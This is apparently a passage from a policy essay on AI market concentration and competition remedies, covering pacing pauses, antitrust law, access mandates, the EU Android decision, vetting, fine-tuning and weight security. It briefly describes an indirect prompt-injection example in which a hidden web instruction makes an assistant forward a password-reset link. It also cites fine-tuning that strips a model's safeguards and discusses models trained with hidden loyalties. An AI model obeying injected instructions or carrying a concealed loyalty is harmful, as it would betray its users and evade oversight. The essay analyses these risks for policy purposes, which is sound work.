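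He also proposed a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

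Two fierce competitors had thus endorsed some form of restraint on the same day, which is easier to imagine with a handful of leading developers than with 30. If each participant in a pause independently had a hypothetical 90% chance of keeping its word, all of them would do so 73% of the time in a group of three but only 35% in a group of ten.

But so far the restraint has gained little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that simulates how AI might speed up its own development. In the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even ten times the estimate would be no more than about a month.

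Waiting periods do better. If they applied throughout the period of rapid progress, the 14-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day version would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. They used the same forecasting model, so their result is not independent support.

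Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). If Lifland is right, whether Chinese developers join the slowdown matters more than whether the United States has three leading developers or eight.

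A mandate could also leave American companies less room to pause. If an American law made weights public before Chinese developers would have caught up, it would shrink the lead an American company could give up during a long pause, even though Chinese companies would still have to train the next model themselves.

### Safety agreements and competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to improve products more slowly could break this law even if everyone involved sincerely feared a disaster.

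In September 2026 Amodei wrote that some safety discussions between competitors would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one, and OpenAI's policy chief said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely from public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk. The allegations are unproven, but the threat of triple damages could discourage even harmless cooperation.

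AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said, as a personal opinion, that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He fears that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

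Companies that limit competition for the sake of safety may still break antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is harmful. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of competition experts, one of whom thinks the ruling may prevent authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Most of the contributors opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts, so their opinions are not a representative survey of the profession.

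Companies probably face much less legal risk when they share research on safeguards or warn each other about attacks than when they agree to limit what they sell. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an antitrust waiver suggests.

A law that imposed the same waiting period on every leading developer would avoid most of this problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. It would also cover a new developer as soon as it reached the frontier. If governments set the pace, it matters less that a small number of developers can reach a private agreement more easily, so this becomes a weaker reason to prefer having few.

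Supervision would get harder to staff as the number of developers grew. Amodei wants the law to place independent evaluators inside every leading AI company, with roughly the access an employee has. Few people have the skills for this work, and ten companies would need about twice as many of them as five.

### Power in few hands

If only one company had the strongest AI, it could gain political power as well as charge high prices. A government that relied on its models for tax collection and defence might hesitate to punish it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", although the company they run is one of those that could gain this power.

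In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider an extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. They ask how advanced AI would change the usual obstacles to a coup. People who seize power usually need the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that did those jobs might not.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into a model that others then use. Or a few people could have sole access to AI abilities such as advanced hacking and strategic planning. The paper's reasoning is careful, but it concerns systems that mostly do not exist yet, so it can show how a coup might work and not how likely one is.

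Sole access is the danger that competition reduces most directly. If four companies have similar models, the people running one of them can't count on being better at hacking than everyone who would oppose them. But outsiders don't have to train a model to get this protection. Paid API access could give courts, legislators and other companies the same abilities, as long as the owner didn't cut them off in a crisis. Publishing the weights would prevent such a cutoff, but it would also enable misuse. Neither API access nor published weights would help if the mandate covers only models on sale and a group uses a stronger one it has kept private.

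If a model has a hidden loyalty, every product built on it could inherit that loyalty, so having more firms build on the same model offers no protection. Separately trained models would offer more protection, but each additional leading developer also has executives who might abuse its power.

### When many products share one fault

Suppose a well-qualified person applies for five jobs, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the five programs make their mistakes independently, she has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five run on the same model and make identical mistakes, the chance is 1 in 10.

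Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, measured this by dividing how often every system fails the same person by how often that would happen if their errors were independent. In the job example, the ratio is 10,000. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

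More developers may bring less variety than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. Multiple-choice tests can't show how often shared errors cause harm in real products, but the results cast doubt on the idea that five leading models give independent answers.

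Some access mandates could make AI models more likely to share the same flaws. If competitors all trained on the same dataset, their models might become more alike. If a law required OpenAI to publish its weights, hundreds of firms might sell versions of one model, and the market would look less concentrated even though their products had the same hidden flaws. Distillation could have a similar effect, since it copies a model's mistakes along with its abilities.

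When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, products that relied on it lost access at the same time. Firms with their own copy of the weights could technically have kept running it, and firms whose products already worked with another company's model could have switched. Requiring developers to sell API access would help in an outage only if firms used that access to make their products work with several suppliers' models.

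### Who checks the developers?

Competitors have reason to look for each other's faults, as Anthropic did when it tested GLM-5.3's safeguards, but also to exaggerate them. Independent evaluators are more credible if they can criticize a developer without risking much of their income. An evaluator that earns equal fees from its clients loses a third of its income when one of three developers drops it, but only a tenth when one of ten does. Having more leading developers could therefore make scrutiny more independent, although evaluating them all would take more people.

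Firms that build on existing models can also add to this scrutiny. A hospital software company that tests Claude on thousands of patient notes may find errors Anthropic never looked for. With API access, it can report them, but it has to trust Anthropic to fix them and can't examine the model's weights to find the cause. It may also keep quiet if it fears losing access. A law that guaranteed access would therefore increase scrutiny more if it also forbade developers from cutting off customers for publishing what they found.

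## Which conditions or alternatives would lower the risk?

A regulator could limit the danger of mandated access to AI models by letting the weights stay on the owner's servers and requiring vetting for customers who want the riskiest abilities. But vetting is hardest on small firms, and it gives the owner new ways to delay a competitor. Other measures, such as public computing power, help competitors without giving anyone a dangerous model. The EU's July 2026 decision on Android phones is one such measure and the most detailed example so far of how to vet AI companies.

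### Opening Android to other assistants

An AI assistant on a phone needs access to the phone's functions as well as a good model. To answer a message for a driver, for example, it must hear the driver call it, read the message and send a reply through the driver's messaging app. Android controls all of these steps, and Google has kept many of the necessary functions almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. About 60% of European mobile users have Android phones. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, points out that most people use only one phone, so an assistant that works badly on that phone can't reach them through another.

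The Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competing services the same access to Android's functions as its own services have, free of charge. According to the European Commission, the decision of 16 July applies this duty to 11 features. Other assistants will be able to respond to their own spoken wake words, see what is on the screen, operate other apps and use the small AI models stored on the phone. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make this work, and another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once.

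An assistant that can read email and operate other apps can do a lot of damage if someone else gains control of it. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the assistant will read. For example, when a user asks for her usual groceries, a product page might contain a hidden instruction to forward a password-reset link from her email. Gemini already faces such attacks, but the decision increases the number of assistants with deep access to phones, and some of their makers may be less careful than Google.

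### Who decides which assistants are safe?

Google may limit five of the 11 features to certified assistants. Two of the five let an assistant operate other apps, and the other three let it change the phone's settings, read data that apps store on the phone, and offer help based on what the user is doing. Google or an independent certifier must assess each application within four weeks. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May.

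Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) argues that this returns too much control to Google, because the five features are almost exactly the ones that matter most to competitors. Google turns broad conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", into detailed criteria. It also approves the outside certifiers, can suspend an assistant it believes is harming users, and appoints the body that hears appeals. In a 2025 decision on iPhones, the Commission refused to let Apple choose which companies could benefit. The April draft of the Android decision would have made Google publish monthly progress reports. The final version automatically makes public only the last report on each feature, so competitors will find it harder to spot delays.

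Google thinks the vetting is too weak. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, object that outside certifiers could approve an assistant without Google's oversight. In Wolters Kluwer's interpretation, though, Google would keep some oversight because it can revoke certificates.

Two of their other objections are stronger. Continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen is not among the five restricted features, so Google can't require certification for it. They also object that users must be allowed to give even the restricted features to an uncertified app, because a scammer could persuade someone to do this. This bypass stops Google from using certification to shut out a competitor completely, but British payment fraud shows that people can be tricked into approving harmful requests.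 Several of the twelve security specialists who signed the article work for companies that sell testing or certification, so they may benefit from stricter rules.

The European Commission replies that users decide which assistants get access, that other companies' assistants need the same consent as Google's to use the microphone and camera, and that EU privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. But consent gives little protection against a hijacked assistant, because the user granted it access before the attack. Extra warnings could help, although Scott Morton notes that technology companies have defeated earlier remedies by burdening users with permission requests and warnings.

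The need for the decision was also disputed. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from an American technology think tank, pointed out that Samsung already preloads Perplexity's assistant with its own wake phrase. It also expected the draft rules to make phones more expensive. The Commission answers that the wake-word rule covers only phones that already have the necessary chip. The Samsung deal shows that a competitor can get deep access, but only if a phone maker agrees to give it.

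On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul all or part of the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, but the case could take years. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a fine of about €4.1 billion over apps that phone makers had to pre-install. That judgment came eight years after the Commission's original decision, and the delay is a good argument for setting access rules before one assistant dominates.

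### Vetting the customers of a model

The same problems would arise if a law required OpenAI or Anthropic to sell access to a model. Suppose a customer had to pay €200,000 to be vetted. That is 10% of a start-up's annual budget of €2 million, but 0.02% of a larger company's budget of €1 billion. A single certificate that every developer had to accept would at least save the start-up from paying several times. A regulator should write the criteria, because a developer could use vague ones to keep competitors out.

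Most customers should not need vetting. A company that makes software for writing patients' notes does not need a model that can break into computer networks. With graded access, the model's owner could sell an ordinary version to anyone and reserve advanced hacking or biology abilities for approved organisations. A small security firm would still bear the cost of approval. The owner might classify a feature as dangerous because it is commercially valuable, so the regulator should ask for evidence of marginal risk and apply the same checks to the owner's own products.

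These levels would need regular review. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, criticised the Commission's approach to Android for having no way to revise access rights as assistants begin to act with less supervision. Access to a model would also need revising if its developer gave it new tools that made it unsafe to sell widely.

### Adapting a model on its owner's servers

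Some companies want to train a model further on their own data, a process called fine-tuning. They can do this without receiving the weights. In one common method, low-rank adaptation, the owner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Suppose one part of the model is a table *W* with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Training produces two thin tables, *B* (8,192 by 16) and *A* (16 by 8,192), and the adapted model uses

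*W* + *BA*

The two thin tables contain 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many as *W*. The owner can store a separate pair for each customer and delete it if that customer misuses the model.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. An owner would therefore need to test each adapted model before the customer could use it, and monitor it afterwards.

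This safer arrangement makes the customer more dependent on the model's owner. The customer has to show its training examples, which may be its most valuable asset, to a possible competitor, and it can't move the adapted model to a cheaper host. The owner could also offer adaptation only for its older models. A law could ban the owner from using the customer's examples for its own products and require it to offer adaptation for every model it adapts for itself.

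### Protecting weights that leave the owner

If a law gave the weights to vetted companies, those companies would need strong security. One useful measure is to limit how much data can leave the servers each day. With a limit of 10 gigabytes, a thief would need 280 days to copy the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3 over the network. At about four bytes per token, the servers could still send out 2.5 billion tokens of answers a day, enough for many small services. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the building and staff would need checks too.

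Better security would lower the risk, but the risk would still grow with the number of companies holding a copy. In the earlier example of 20 companies, cutting each one's annual risk from 1% to 0.1% would lower the chance of at least one theft over five years from 63% to about 10%. A 10% chance may be acceptable for an ordinary model, but not for one that could help someone start an epidemic.

Few start-ups could afford a specially protected data centre, so most approved recipients might be large cloud companies. A law meant to weaken a few powerful firms would then strengthen others. The owner might also demand better security from recipients than it has itself. Requiring the same standard from both would discourage that.

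### Refusals, liability and an end date

An owner needs a lawful way to refuse a dangerous customer. It could suspend the customer immediately, but the suspension would end after, say, ten days unless an independent body confirmed it. The Android decision is a poor model for this because it lets Google appoint the appeal body. The owner may claim, sometimes correctly, that revealing its evidence would teach criminals how to avoid detection, so the body would need to review that evidence confidentially. Even a ten-day suspension could badly damage a start-up with only one product. Making the owner pay compensation for unjustified suspensions would discourage it from using them against competitors.

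Making recipients liable for harm caused by their carelessness would encourage them to check their own customers. But a start-up with $2 million can't pay for $500 million of damage, so the law might require insurance. The average annual loss would be $50,000 if the chance of such damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and $500,000 if it is 1 in 1,000. Insurers have little experience to help them choose between these figures, and a premium based on the higher one could keep small firms out. An owner could also keep them out by demanding unlimited compensation in its contracts, so the regulator would need to set the terms of liability.

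An end date for mandated access would protect the owner from an outdated duty and make the regulator reconsider the evidence, but it would also make long-term investment riskier for firms that depend on access. The period should start when access works. If Google's duty to share search data had ended five years after it took effect, more than half of that time would have passed before Google first delivered data under the stricter rules. An end date would be useless for published model weights because people could keep using the copies they had downloaded.

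### Public computing power

None of these conditions gives a competitor the chips to train its own model. Governments can provide access to some chips through public supercomputers. The EU is investing about €10 billion between 2021 and 2027 in supercomputers and "AI factories", centres that offer companies computing time and technical help. EuroHPC JU (2025), the EU body that runs the programme, says some of its access routes let projects start within a few days.

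Researchers have already trained large models on public supercomputers. In 2022, an international group trained BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, on 384 Nvidia chips in a French public supercomputer. In 2025, Swiss universities used a public supercomputer to train Apertus, with 70 billion weights. Both groups published far more about their data and methods than leading developers do. But neither model matched the best commercial ones of its time, and there is no evidence that either reduced market concentration.

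One reason is scale, since the EU's €10 billion, spread over seven years and many users, is about what the chips in the single Meta system described earlier would cost. A government could give one promising developer most of the computing time, but it might choose badly, and dozens of smaller firms would get less. The EU plans larger "gigafactories" with private investors. *The European Union's AI Factories*, a study by the think tank interface, advises placing the gigafactories near existing talent and innovative companies, because weaker regions may struggle to attract industrial users.

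Public money spent on Nvidia's chips also increases demand at the most concentrated stage of the industry. The safety risk is easier to control because a public operator can require users to test their models. But it can control what they do with the weights after training only if its contracts cover this.

### Mergers, partnerships and exclusive deals

Regulators can also try to stop the industry from becoming more concentrated. Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than restoring competition later. The Digital Markets Act requires the large platforms it covers to tell the European Commission about planned purchases of digital companies, even those too small for an ordinary merger review.

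Partnerships are harder to judge because a start-up may need the money. Meyers and Bourreau think partnerships have generally helped competition, but they recommend close attention to exclusive terms. Anthropic, for example, promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years and made a similar deal with Google. These commitments let the cloud companies plan their data centres, but smaller cloud companies can't compete for money that Anthropic has already committed.

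Britain's competition authority examined five AI deals in 2024 and 2025, including Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. It found that four fell outside its merger powers and cleared the fifth, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection. These cases suggest that reviews will change little unless regulators have power over partnerships that don't give one company control of the other. *AI and Market Concentration*, by von Thun, Radsch and Nie, goes further and proposes breaking up some companies and regulating cloud computing as a public utility.

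Scott Morton argues for a separate investigation of the Gemini partnership that Apple and Google announced in January 2026, because the Android decision does not cover iPhones. The two companies control more than 99% of phones in the EU, according to the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

Limiting exclusive data deals would not require the transfer of models either. A government could limit exclusivity to six months without adopting the compulsory licence that García proposed. Publishers could still refuse a later buyer or charge more than a start-up could afford, so the effect might be small.

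### Cheaper switching between cloud companies

Cloud companies often charge customers for moving their data out. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act is due to ban these charges for customers who switch provider. Until then, providers may recover only their costs. France's telecoms regulator decided that switching adds no transfer cost. Large providers also use free cloud credits to attract start-ups. France limits these credits to one year and forbids exclusivity conditions on them.

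Meyers and Bourreau describe an economic model of a dominant cloud company and its smaller rivals. In the model, banning switching fees benefits customers if other switching costs are not too high. Customers switch in both directions, so the dominant company also gains some. Total welfare falls because the ban hurts the dominant company more than it helps customers. Providers might also raise their other prices, and small providers could find it harder to adjust.

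The fee is probably a minor obstacle for a large AI developer. At a hypothetical $50 per terabyte, moving 1,000 terabytes would cost $50,000, far less than training a leading model costs. Rewriting software for another company's chips could cost much more. The ban is therefore more likely to help small application makers than to loosen the ties between leading developers and their cloud partners.

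### Comparing the measures

The last column of this table rates the evidence that each measure would help competition.

| Measure | Shortage addressed | Reversible? | Main risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access with vetting for risky abilities | Strong models for application makers | Mostly; answers already sent remain | Misuse before the owner detects it | Moderate for products, from telephone networks; weak for new developers |
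| Adaptation on the owner's servers | Specialised models | Mostly; the owner can delete the adapted version | Fine-tuning removes safeguards | Weak |
| Weights for vetted firms | Models that firms can run independently | Only if no copy leaks | Theft | None from a comparable mandate |
| Public compute | Chips | Yes, for future computing time | Too little for any one developer | Weak; it has produced models, but no measured fall in concentration |
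| Merger and partnership review | Independent competitors | Difficult after companies combine | Start-ups lose funding | Weak |
| Limits on exclusive data deals | Licensed text and other content | Yes, for future deals | Lower income for publishers | Very weak; mostly proposals |
| Ban on cloud switching fees | Choice of cloud company | Yes | Higher prices for other services | Weak; mainly theory |
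| Direct transfer of chat histories | A new chatbot's knowledge of its user | Only for future transfers | Exposure of private chats | Moderate, from mobile phone numbers |
| Equal access to phones | A way to reach users | Mostly; copied data and completed actions remain | Hijacked or malicious assistants | None yet from Android |
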